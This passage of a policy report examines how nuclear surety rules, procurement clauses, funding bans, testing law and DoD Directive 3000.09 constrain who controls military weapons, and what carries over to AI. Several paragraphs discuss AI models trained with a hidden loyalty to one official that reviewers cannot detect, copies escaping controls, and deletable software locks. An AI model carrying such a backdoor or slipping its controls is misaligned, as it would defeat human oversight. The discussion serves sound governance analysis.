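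In normal times a unit has the weapon while a higher headquarters has the code. When the President authorises use, the headquarters sends the code down the command channels, and the crew enters it. The correct code opens the path for the signals that arm the weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) also requires modern code-operated locks to allow only a limited number of wrong attempts. The crew must be able to relock the weapon at any time before launch or release. Any attack on the lock must trigger an indicator that stays on until authorised staff reset it, so that an intruder cannot hide the attempt.

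A PAL therefore separates having a weapon from being able to use it. It does not check who enters the code or why. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, including the American officer guarding the weapon, in which case the weapon would be as ready for use as before. That officer would also have as much power over it as before. Buying the lock made it possible to split control, but somebody still had to decide who would hold the code.

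### Two people who can check each other

The two-person rule covers the people who work on the weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, with few exceptions. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step in the task. The Air Force also designates "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

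Other rules make it harder for one of the two to deceive the other. A two-person team puts numbered seals on the launch panels and other sensitive equipment, and a two-person team inspects them at each change of crew. Nobody may have simultaneous access to a combination of codes and devices that would reveal everything needed for a launch. The Pentagon does not let people who have learned how someone might bypass a weapon's protections serve on two-person teams with access to a weapon, presumably because they could do something their partner would not recognise. The U.S. Air Force has directed studies of how an unauthorised launch might happen, and the missile safety rules require closer supervision of visiting commanders who have read such studies.

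The two-person rule does little against two people who conspire, and it weakens when both get used to skipping procedures. In 2013 the Air Force punished missile officers for leaving a blast door open while a crewmate slept, which violated the requirement that both officers be awake whenever the door is unsecured.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile, adds a check between separate command posts. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, with two officers on duty in each. A launch goes roughly as follows:

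1. A coded order reaches the centres. Both officers in a centre must authenticate it before they send any command. The Air Force's design criteria require that the launch centres not contain enough information to generate a launch before an order arrives.
2. The officers enter the codes they have received and send a command that enables the missiles. This step does the job that a PAL does on a bomb.
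3. They operate their launch controls together. The controls are too far apart for one person to work them all.
4. The missile treats the command as one vote. If a second centre sends the same command, the missile launches without waiting any longer.
5. If no second vote comes, a timer starts. It must run for at least 30 minutes, and during that time other centres can cancel the launch. If nobody does, the missile launches when the timer runs out.

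The second centre's agreement is therefore not always necessary. The delayed launch lets a single centre retaliate if an attack has destroyed the other four. Engineers use the term k-of-n authorisation for a rule that at least *k* of *n* designated people must approve an action. A Minuteman launch requires two of two officers in a centre, and then either two of five centres at once or one of five with no objection for half an hour. The delayed route partly meets Lemnitzer's objection, because losing a headquarters or a neighbouring centre does not permanently prevent the surviving crew from acting on an order it has received.

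A delay is useful only if somebody is watching, so at least two centres must normally monitor each missile in the squadron and be able to stop its launch. If one centre can launch a missile and no other centre can monitor it or stop the launch, the rules call for somebody to lock the missile's safety switch by hand or, in some cases, for the crew to follow special procedures for working alone. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must start cancelling it immediately. The rules also apply in wartime, and the Air Force may not change them on its own. Commanders may depart from some of them in an emergency, but even then nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

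### How the rules reach the people who build weapons

These arrangements became purchasing requirements through surety, the Pentagon's word for safety, security and control together. The four surety standards date from 1960. For years they appeared in Directive 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013). An instruction with the same number, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), replaced it in December 2024. The standards require measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, to prevent accidental arming or launch, and to prevent deliberate arming or launch "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority".

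The fourth standard used to require only "adequate security". It now covers unauthorised access and actions "by physical or digital means". According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, this was the first substantive change to the standards since 1960, and officials made it because newer nuclear systems rely more on digital technology. The instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without "absolute assurance that the event will not occur".

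The Air Force's design criteria turn these general aims into engineering requirements. A design must prevent any two independent human errors or unauthorised acts from authorising, arming or launching a weapon. The chance of an accidental programmed launch of a missile must be below one in a trillion over the system's lifetime. Deliberate misuse is harder to express as a probability, since an insider chooses when and how to act. The Air Force does have numerical standards for protecting launch codes, but designers must request them from its safety office.

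One of the manual's criteria is close to what a ban on single-official control would need. The main text requires the system to prevent any one operator from sending the authorisation or launch command, so one operator can send neither. A temporary memorandum of September 2023 replaced "or" with "and", which could mean that one operator may send either command as long as someone else sends the other. The Air Force may not have intended this change, but a contractor could build quite different systems from the two wordings.

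Aircraft with several crew members need separate controls, so that two people must consent before a nuclear weapon can be used. But ground staff can set a bypass before take-off if one person is to fly the aircraft in combat. Designers who cannot meet a criterion may ask for a formal deviation, and the Air Force does not have to refit older systems just because the criteria have become stricter.

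### What happens without certification

Certification puts these criteria into practice. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last changed in March 2026, requires it for equipment, software, facilities, procedures, people and units. When a programme office plans a new system or a change that might affect certification, it files an impact statement. Specialists decide what evidence they need, and the office supplies tests and analyses. The Air Force Safety Center, the service's independent agency for this purpose, judges whether the design is safe. An under secretary of defense must approve the system's safety rules. The command that will use the system then trains and screens its people, and the first unit must pass an inspection.

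The item appears on the Air Force's master list as certified for nuclear operations only after that. An item that has passed only the design stage is not allowed to support nuclear operations, but it can still enter service for other work. This makes it easier for officials to refuse nuclear certification without grounding a whole fleet. The Air Force declared the F-35A fighter ready for combat in 2016 but did not certify it to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb until October 2023.

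Certification can also lapse. A modification that affects certification sends the item back to the start of the process, and the Air Force can restrict an individual item by serial number at any time. Units can lose their certification too. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, whose crew flew them to Louisiana. Several people had skipped required checks, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The Air Force withdrew the bomb wing's nuclear certification until it had retrained and passed new inspections.

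The certification instruction binds contractors when the Air Force writes it into their contracts or when they work on nuclear systems. It also bars the Air Force from letting an ally use American nuclear weapons unless the ally's systems, equipment and procedures meet the same criteria. Software has its own criteria, set out in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). Engineers were rewriting them in June 2025, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

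The safety office judges designs but has no duty to confirm that the manufacturer built each part exactly to the approved specification, so other inspectors and tests have to catch any difference. This gap would matter even more for AI, because a certified software design is of little use if someone has loaded a different version.

Responsibility for surety is also divided between departments. The Energy Department develops and produces the warheads, and the military holds and operates them. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) describes the purpose as "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility". The division makes it harder for one department to quietly lower its standards, but the President can dismiss the heads of both.

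### The President needs nobody's agreement

The whole system restrains people below the President. Pentagon policy makes the President "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". It defines deliberate unauthorised use to include a detonation "not authorized by the President", so an attack that a President orders for corrupt or deranged reasons would not count as unauthorised use under that definition.

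A President may consult advisers before ordering a launch but does not have to. He proves his identity to a military command centre with a code kept on a card, and staff there send the order to the crews. Any of these people could refuse, but their assigned job is to confirm that the order is genuine. No other official has formal power to approve or veto the decision.

The President's sole authority to order a nuclear strike keeps the decision away from generals and allows a quick response, since a missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour. The case for speed is much weaker when the United States would be using nuclear weapons first. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the Secretary of Defense to certify that a first-use order was valid and the Attorney General to certify that it was legal, though the President could dismiss either of them.

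Major Harold Hering ran into this limit in 1973. Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to command a missile crew when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane President. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. This position has some merit, because letting crews assess the President's mental health before obeying would give unelected officers a veto and make deterrence less credible. But nobody else in the chain was responsible for asking his question either.

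In August 1974, as Watergate brought down Richard Nixon, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly tried to fill the gap by telling military leaders to check any unusual order from the White House with him before acting on it. Newspapers reported the story that month, and Schlesinger later supported its main point. No written order has been found, and accounts differ on what he said and to whom. The instruction, if he gave it, resembled the 1867 law that required every order to go through Grant, but no statute would have protected an officer who followed it.

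The legal position was still unclear in November 2017, when a Senate committee held a hearing on the President's nuclear authority. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, testified that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

### The dispute over the zeros

The locks can also fail if the people who set the codes do not want them. Kennedy's order on weapons in Europe did not cover Minuteman missiles in the United States, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the missiles eventually got locks but that Strategic Air Command set all the codes to eight zeros. By his account, its commanders feared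 that real codes might delay a wartime launch, and the zeros stayed in place until 1977.

The Air Force denied Blair's account to Congress in 2014, stating that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile. Blair stood by his story. He had first-hand experience of the launch centres, while the Air Force had records that outsiders cannot see. The public evidence does not settle the matter. The risk he described is real either way, because an inspector who examined only the hardware would find a working lock even if the code were all zeros. To catch the problem, an independent inspector would also have to check how the codes are chosen and who knows them.

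### AI in nuclear command

US policy already limits the role of AI in this chain. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A new government could change either commitment.

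In section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress declared a similar principle, that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section covers the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a President's decision. Unlike the surety standards, it has no certification process, and it sets no penalty. Senators took up a firmer ban on AI launch decisions in 2026.

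Section 1638 supports keeping the two officers in each launch centre rather than having software authenticate orders and turn the keys. It protects human action in carrying out the President's decision but does not require a second person to agree with that decision.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the nuclear approach would suit other military systems. Whether or not a weapon is nuclear, its buyer can withhold authorisation codes from the unit that operates it, require two approvals for dangerous commands, give other command posts time to cancel those commands, and field only what an independent office has certified.

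The physical setting of nuclear weapons is harder to reproduce for AI. The United States has fewer than 4,000 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, and guards can watch the doors of the buildings and silos that contain them. Someone with enough access can copy an AI model to another computer while the original stays in place, and the copy need not include the controls that surrounded the original. A permissive action link (PAL) sits inside the weapon, where an intruder would have to defeat the hardware, but an administrator may be able to delete a software lock that was meant to restrain them.

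Requiring two people is also harder when a system is used often. No Minuteman crew has ever received a real order to launch, so the need for two officers has never delayed a real launch. Military staff may use an AI system hundreds of times a day. If every request needed a second approval, work would become very slow, and approvers would soon approve requests without reading them. A workable rule would have to reserve the second approval for a small number of dangerous actions. Frequent updates create a similar problem. Nuclear-style certification of each modification is tolerable for a missile that changes slowly, but developers may revise an AI model every few weeks.

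The two-person rule may be the hardest part to transfer to AI, because each person must be able to detect a wrong act by the other. A missile officer can see a colleague reach for the wrong switch, but an engineer reviewing a new version of an AI model cannot reliably tell from its billions of parameters whether a colleague has trained it to obey one particular official. Two people could sign off on the update and formally comply with the rule without being able to detect the sabotage.

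## Contracts, tests and funding bans as enforcement since the 1970s

Few weapons go through a process like nuclear certification. For most military purchases, Congress and presidents have instead enforced legal limits with tools such as funding riders, contract clauses and tests that must be finished before production can increase. Some of these rules have lasted for decades, but officials got around others within months.

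### Two funding bans

In the early 1980s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Congress tried to stop this through a series of riders known as the Boland Amendments, after Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Department of Defense from using funds to support armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua" (Macmillan, *The Boland Amendments, 1982 and 1984*). The Reagan administration replied that its purpose was to keep weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador, and it continued the aid.

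*Boland Amendment Provisions*, a White House memorandum in the Reagan Library, lists five versions of the rule in less than five years. For fiscal 1984, Congress capped aid to the Contras at $24 million. The text of the cap, also in the Reagan Library, covered spending that "would have the effect" of supporting their operations, so officials could no longer avoid the cap by describing their intentions differently. In October 1984, Congress cut off military aid completely, in a ban that applied to the CIA, the Pentagon and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities".

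Staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the President's foreign policy office in the White House, then took over the work. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, helped raise money from private donors and ran a supply network through private companies. Saudi Arabia gave millions more. North and his superior, the national security adviser John Poindexter, also sent the Contras part of the profits from secret arms sales to Iran, a diversion that vLex's *Iran-Contra Affair* describes as illegal. The ban applied to the named agencies' use of money from Congress, and this money came from other sources.

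White House lawyers later argued that the ban might never have covered the NSC. A 1987 paper in the Reagan Library maintained that Congress had left the point unclear and had restricted "defense and intelligence agency spending, not conduct". The loose drafting made this arguable. But the encyclopedia entry *Boland Amendment* notes that Reagan signed the riders year after year without telling his officials that he considered them unconstitutional or inapplicable to the NSC. His administration took that position only after the operation became public. The congressional committees that investigated wrote in their report that "too many laws were cut down" by officials who found them inconvenient, a passage that a White House lawyer copied into a memorandum now in the Reagan Library.

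The Iran-Contra operation began to come to light in October 1986, when Nicaraguan troops shot down a supply plane and captured a former US Marine, who admitted he had been delivering military supplies. A month later a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran, as the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022) recounts. No auditor or contracting officer uncovered the operation. When the plane was shot down, the ban on military aid to the Contras had been in force for two years, and Congress was already about to resume the aid.

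The Boland Amendments also carried no criminal penalty, unlike the 1867 law on Grant's orders. Prosecutors relied mainly on other offences, such as lying to Congress and destroying documents. They won eleven convictions, but appeals courts overturned those of North and Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in December 1992. Congress closed part of the gap in 1991. Since then, a President who orders a covert action has had to approve it in writing, name each government agency that will take part and disclose whether any outside party will help pay for it.

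In 2002 Poindexter returned to government to run an office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its main project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to search large collections of travel, financial and other records for signs of terrorist planning. Newspapers and civil liberties groups attacked it as mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2003 Congress made further funding conditional on a detailed report and barred deployment of the system against Americans without a new law. That September it cut off the programme's funding and had Poindexter's office closed.

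The ban ended the programme but not all of the research. The same section of the funding law exempted counterterrorism analysis tools described in a classified annex. Officials could deploy those tools only for military operations abroad or for foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two core parts of Total Information Awareness had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency under the names Topsail and Basketball.

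Unlike in Iran-Contra, Congress had approved the exception. Still, the public could see that a named programme had lost its money but not which parts would survive. Software is easy to rename and move to another office, so a funding ban on an AI system would have to describe what the system does, not just name the project, to avoid the same result.

### Clauses that bind contractors

The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate, restricts how federal agencies keep and share records about individuals. If an agency hires a company to run a system of these records on its behalf, the agency must apply the Act to that system, and the company's staff count as government employees for the Act's criminal penalties. A standard FAR clause puts these duties into the contract and requires the contractor to pass them on to subcontractors. A similar requirement for military AI would help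 where a model reaches the armed forces inside another company's product.

The contractor rules have survived the FAR rewrite. The law firm Schwabe's survey *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* found that the June 2026 proposal kept every statutory privacy requirement. The drafters deleted a separate section on privacy training only because the contract clause already required the training. They also confirmed that an agency's civil liability does not extend to contractors who design or develop a records system but do not operate it. That exclusion may be reasonable for a filing system, where the operator handles the sensitive records, but in a rule on control of AI weapons it would leave out the developers, who have the best chance to hide something in the software.

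The Privacy Act has lasted 50 years but is not very strong. Someone who sues for damages must prove actual harm, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that emotional distress does not count. The maximum criminal fine is $5,000. The contractor rules also do not cover a database that a company builds for its own business and then sells access to. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and that its staff had searched the American part of the data five times in two and a half years.

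The equal-opportunity clause had a much more active enforcer, an office in the Labor Department. President Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of September 1965 required federal contractors not to discriminate in employment and to take "affirmative action" to ensure equal treatment. The Labor Department office could inspect a contractor's records, seek back pay for workers, and ask for the contract to be ended or the company to be barred from future ones. Contracting officers put the clause into contracts but did not control its enforcement, so a Navy buyer who cared only about getting ships on time could not easily let a shipyard ignore it.

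The clause seems to have changed behaviour. The economist Conrad Miller found in 2017 that five years after a workplace first came under the order, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising even after the order no longer applied to the workplace, perhaps because employers had changed how they recruited.

President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025. He told the Labor Department to stop enforcing it immediately and allowed contractors to follow the old rules for another 90 days. His replacement order used contracts to enforce a different policy, requiring contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that violated anti-discrimination law. The Labor Department office also enforced two similar requirements, for disabled workers and for veterans. Those remained in force because Congress had written them into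 statutes in the 1970s.

Section 889 of the NDAA for fiscal 2019 is newer and has run into fewer difficulties. Congress was concerned that China's government could spy through equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. From August 2019 agencies could not buy the equipment when it was an essential or substantial part of a system. From August 2020 they could not contract with a company that used such equipment in its own operations, even for work unrelated to the government, so a firm that wanted to sell software to the Army had to check its own security cameras.

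Contractors must declare whether they supply or use the banned equipment. A company that knowingly lies may have to pay three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive part of the money. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, an argument that had succeeded in *Lovett*. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020 and treated the ban as a condition on federal spending. The statute allows waivers, and the Director of National Intelligence gave the Pentagon a temporary one for low-risk purchases.

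The FAR rewrite changed only minor details of how section 889 is applied. According to Schwabe, the proposed text would put section 889 on a single "do-not-buy" list with the bans on TikTok, certain foreign drones and other products. Contractors would have to make a reasonable inquiry but would not need an audit, and they would have 72 hours to report a violation instead of the one business day in the original clause. The executive branch can loosen such details, but only Congress can lift the ban itself. Congress has since used the same yearly law to ban DeepSeek, a Chinese AI product, from government use (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

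An inspector can identify a Huawei router by its label. A hidden loyalty to one official would be much harder to find in an AI model, and a contractor could honestly declare that it knew of none even if the model had one.

### The rule against contracting out command

A FAR rule on "inherently governmental" functions, which only government personnel may perform, comes closest to the subject of military control. A 1996 amendment, announced in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Circular 90–37*, added the policy to the regulation. Its examples in *Subpart 7.5* included "the command of military forces", especially the leadership of troops in combat and supporting roles.

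The entry has survived the rewrite so far. It remains in Part 7 of *FAR Overhaul*, the model text that agencies adopted as a deviation, with "commanding" in place of "the command of". The FAR Council's formal proposal of June 2026, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would move it to Part 37, on service contracts, at 37.301-2(a)(3). The drafters explained that planners need to know which work is off limits before they plan a service contract.

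Before asking for bids, an agency must determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. Under the proposal, the assessment should emphasise how far the arrangement restricts the "discretionary authority, decision-making responsibility, or accountability" of the officials who use the contractor's work. This test would be useful for AI. If a company runs a targeting service and officers approve 300 of its recommendations an hour, the officers formally keep command but may have little real discretion. The proposal also requires special oversight, including enough qualified government staff to monitor the work, when contractors' analyses or recommendations can influence government decisions.

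Enforcement is fairly weak. The agency that wants the service decides whether the work is inherently governmental, and the White House budget office may review and change that decision. Bidders can protest, but in 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which hears such complaints for Congress, rejected a challenge to contracts for armed convoy escorts in Iraq. Large numbers of armed contractors kept working there. In September 2007, guards from the company Blackwater protecting American diplomats killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. The government had formally kept command while relying on private companies for much of the armed work.

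The Anti-Pinkerton Act of 1893 bars the government from hiring private armies. Congress passed it after Pinkerton detectives fought striking steelworkers in Pennsylvania. Part 37 of *FAR Overhaul* applies the ban to organisations that offer "quasi-military armed forces for hire" but exempts companies that provide guards, even armed ones. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 37* made that text binding on Pentagon contracting officers from February 2026.

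No such statute requires the specific entry on military command, so a new review process could cover it. OMB describes the process as a comprehensive review of the FAR, with public input, at least every four years. In the companion document on Part 1, the FAR Council explains that provisions stay in force until a formal rulemaking removes them, unless a clause contains its own expiry date. Schwabe therefore overstates the proposal when he writes that provisions not required by statute will expire after four years unless the FAR Council renews them. Still, every few years, officials who work for the President would decide again whether the entry on command is justified.

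Even if the rule lasts, it prevents companies from holding command but does not limit how much command one official may hold. An agency would still comply if it bought a drone fleet outright and gave one officer all the credentials.

### Tests before full production

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, is part of a stronger mechanism because it can hold up production. Congress created the office in 1983 after complaints that the services were buying weapons that did not work in realistic conditions. The present law on operational testing, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, dates from November 1989 and works in stages:

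1. The military first buys a small batch. GovInfo reproduces the definition of this "low-rate" production as the minimum quantity needed to supply test articles, set up a production base and allow an orderly increase. If the batch exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Secretary of Defense must give Congress the reasons.
2. For a major programme, the director of DOT&E approves the test plan in writing and decides how many items the testers need.
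3. Military users test the weapon. Computer simulation alone does not count, and the manufacturer's employees may not take part except in jobs they would also do in combat.
4. The director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
5. The Pentagon may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the congressional defence committees have the report.

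Congress must receive the report in "precisely the same form" as the Secretary of Defense, who may attach comments but may not soften the text. This protects the director well from pressure, although the Secretary can still weaken the office by cutting its staff, as Hegseth did in 2025. The director has no veto, so the Pentagon can go ahead even after a damning report, and only Congress can stop it, by withholding money.

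The law has been in force for more than 35 years, but the Pentagon can still buy and use a system before full production. The F-35 fighter did not get its full-rate production decision until March 2024, more than seven years after the Air Force declared it ready for combat. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft by then. Congress has responded to some of these gaps. Since 2006 the director has had to report as soon as practicable if the Pentagon decides to use a system in operations, or to release procurement money for it, before the final decision. In 2017 Congress added parts of the missile defence system to the programmes that must finish testing first.

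AI software may avoid the testing process, because the law covers major programmes. The NDAA for fiscal 2020, enacted in December 2019, lets the Pentagon develop software through a separate pathway without treating it as a major programme, and Hegseth made that pathway the preferred one in March 2025. The director can add a programme to the DOT&E list, but only if someone notices the software and the director chooses to add it. Software also has no clear equivalent of full-rate production, since a model can be copied without a factory. A similar rule for AI would have to block something else, such as connecting the model to weapons or giving it to more than a set number of units.

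The director also has to answer only the questions in the law, and could truthfully report that a drone fleet is highly effective and suitable for combat even if it instantly obeys one person.

### Germany's vote on armed drones

In Germany, parliament can hold up a military purchase before the government signs the contract. Since 1981, the government has submitted large military contracts to the Budget Committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The threshold was €25 million during the dispute over armed drones. The practice originally rested on a committee decision rather than a special statute, but governments have been reluctant to ignore the legislators who approve their budgets.

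The Defence Ministry wanted to lease Heron TP drones, an Israeli model that can carry missiles. In 2017 the Social Democrats, the junior coalition party, refused to support the deal. A year later the committee approved the lease for reconnaissance only. The coalition partners had agreed that the Bundestag would debate the legal and ethical questions before deciding whether to arm the drones. It held the debate in 2020, but that December the Social Democrats said it had not gone far enough and again withheld their support.

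A new coalition led by the Social Democrats agreed in November 2021 to arm the drones under binding and transparent conditions, and rejected extrajudicial killings. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the committee approved the purchase of 140 missiles with conditions on their use. The Constitutional Court has required since 1994 that the Bundestag approve armed missions abroad, so parliament has a say over both the weapon and its deployment.

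Critics of the delay argued that it left German soldiers in Afghanistan and Mali without protection that their allies had. They had a point, since nobody had proposed using the drones for anything like the American campaign of targeted killings. Supporters could reply that the delay forced the ministry to explain in public how it would use the weapon before it owned one. The committee could block the deal only because a governing party disagreed with the ministry, so it would not have stopped a chancellor with a loyal majority. Its power over the purchase also ends once the missiles arrive. After that, the conditions depend on the armed forces and on later votes about deployments.

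### What the lasting rules had in common

| Rule | Legal basis | Enforcer outside the buying office | What it could stop | Visibility to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boland Amendments, 1982–86 | Statute, changed repeatedly | Congress | Spending by named agencies | Very low | White House staff evaded the ban |
| Privacy Act contract rules, 1974 | Statute | Courts and prosecutors | Little in advance | Moderate; agencies publish notices of record systems | In force, with large gaps |
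| Operational test law, 1989 | Statute | DOT&E and Congress | Full-rate production | Fairly high, apart from classified findings | In force; long low-rate production weakens it |
| Ban on contracting out command, 1996 | Regulation | White House budget office; bidders through protests | Award of a contract | Moderate | In force, but narrow |
| Total Information Awareness ban, 2003 | Statute | Congress | Money for one programme | High for the ban, low for the exceptions | Programme ended; parts continued |
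| Equal-opportunity clause, 1965 | Presidential order | Labor Department | Current and future contracts | High | Revoked in 2025 |
| Section 889, 2018 | Statute | Courts, helped by whistleblowers | Purchases and contracts | High | In force |
| German drone approval, 2017–22 | Parliamentary practice | Budget Committee | Signature of the contract | High | Delayed armed drones until conditions were agreed |

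These selected cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show that any feature caused a rule to last. A rule that looks durable may also have been evaded without anyone finding out. The cases are still useful for seeing how particular features helped or failed.

The clearest comparison is inside the Labor Department, where one office enforced three similar requirements against many of the same contractors. In January 2025 the President ended the equal-opportunity clause, which rested on an earlier president's executive order, while the other two requirements stayed in force because they rested on statutes. A statute does not guarantee compliance, as the Boland Amendments showed, and the equal-opportunity clause lasted more than 59 years without one. But it lasted because ten presidents in a row chose to keep it, which is a poor basis for a rule meant to restrain a president.

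An enforcer outside the buyer's chain of command helps restrain a buyer who is in a hurry. The Labor Department could insist on a clause the Navy disliked, and DOT&E can criticise a weapon the Army favours. But both are part of the executive branch, so both answer to the President. Congress, the courts and the Bundestag are harder for one official to control, but they usually act more slowly and need somebody to tell them what is happening.

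Rules that hold up money or production have an advantage over rules that only punish people afterwards, because officials who want the product must deal with them first. The test law and the German committee both worked this way. The advantage depends on officials having no other way to get what they want. The Boland Amendments blocked one source of money, and North found others. With AI, officials could avoid a rule by using a copy of the model on another network or a prototype agreement that the rule does not mention.

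Secrecy seems to have been a major reason the ban on Contra funding failed, and to have allowed parts of Total Information Awareness to continue with little public debate. Section 889, by contrast, covers ordinary commercial equipment that employees can recognise and report. Much military AI will be classified, so Congress could not rely on the public to notice violations. It would need inspectors with clearances and a requirement that officials report to its committees.

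Section 889 has also lasted because it has political support that drafters cannot write into a rule. Presidents of both parties have wanted to keep Huawei out of government networks, so senior officials have had little reason to evade the ban. The Boland Amendments restricted a policy that President Reagan cared about deeply, and his own staff got around them. A rule against single-official control would be in a similar position, because the officials best placed to evade it would be among those it was meant to restrain.

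## Rules for autonomous weapons since 2012

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. According to Lawfare, its ten-year term ended in 2022. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. The new version is 24 pages, up from 15, and adds a flowchart and a working group to advise weapons programmes, according to Breaking Defense.

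The directive covers the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of weapons. It also applies to prototypes that the military uses in operations, so a programme office cannot avoid it by choosing an OT agreement over a FAR contract. That makes it the closest thing the United States has to a procurement rule on who controls military AI.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it. The 2023 version replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator", but the change has little effect because the newer glossary defines an operator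 as a person.

The 2023 version allows a "specific target group" to be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026, gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person chose.

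Some weapons could fit more than one definition. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack. If only a setting or an operating procedure keeps a fleet semi-autonomous, anyone who can change it could make the fleet autonomous.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore does not cover software that recommends a thousand targets a day to human pilots or unarmed drones that track members of a legislature.

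### Human judgment without approval of each strike

The directive's best-known clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not contain the phrase "always in the loop", though readers often take the clause to mean that a person must approve every attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official used the phrase to describe the human role.

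The clause cannot require approval of each strike, because the same directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose their own targets. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun against incoming missiles has used judgment in deciding when and where to activate it and what it may shoot at. Approving each shot would take too long. According to Just Security, the US government told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left "appropriate" vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

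The clause requires designers to leave room for the commander's judgment, but it does not restrain the commander. It sets no minimum number of people who must exercise that judgment, so one colonel would be enough.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks, and wants an international treaty instead. Two days before Carter signed the first directive, it had called for a ban in a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. One of its reasons was that a dictator could use such weapons against his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him.

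Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). He defended the policy again in War on the Rocks in 2025, arguing that it had never required a human in the loop. There is a sound military reason not to require one, since an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that had to wait for approval would then be useless. The directive's tests also benefit commanders, who have their own reasons to want reliable weapons.

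This debate is mostly about whether a machine may choose whom to kill, but that question is connected to who may command the machine. If a person had to approve each strike, someone trying to seize power with a drone fleet would need the cooperation of many operators, any of whom might refuse. The critics' rule would therefore restore some of the check that automation removes, with the military disadvantages that defenders describe.

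### Who signs the two senior reviews

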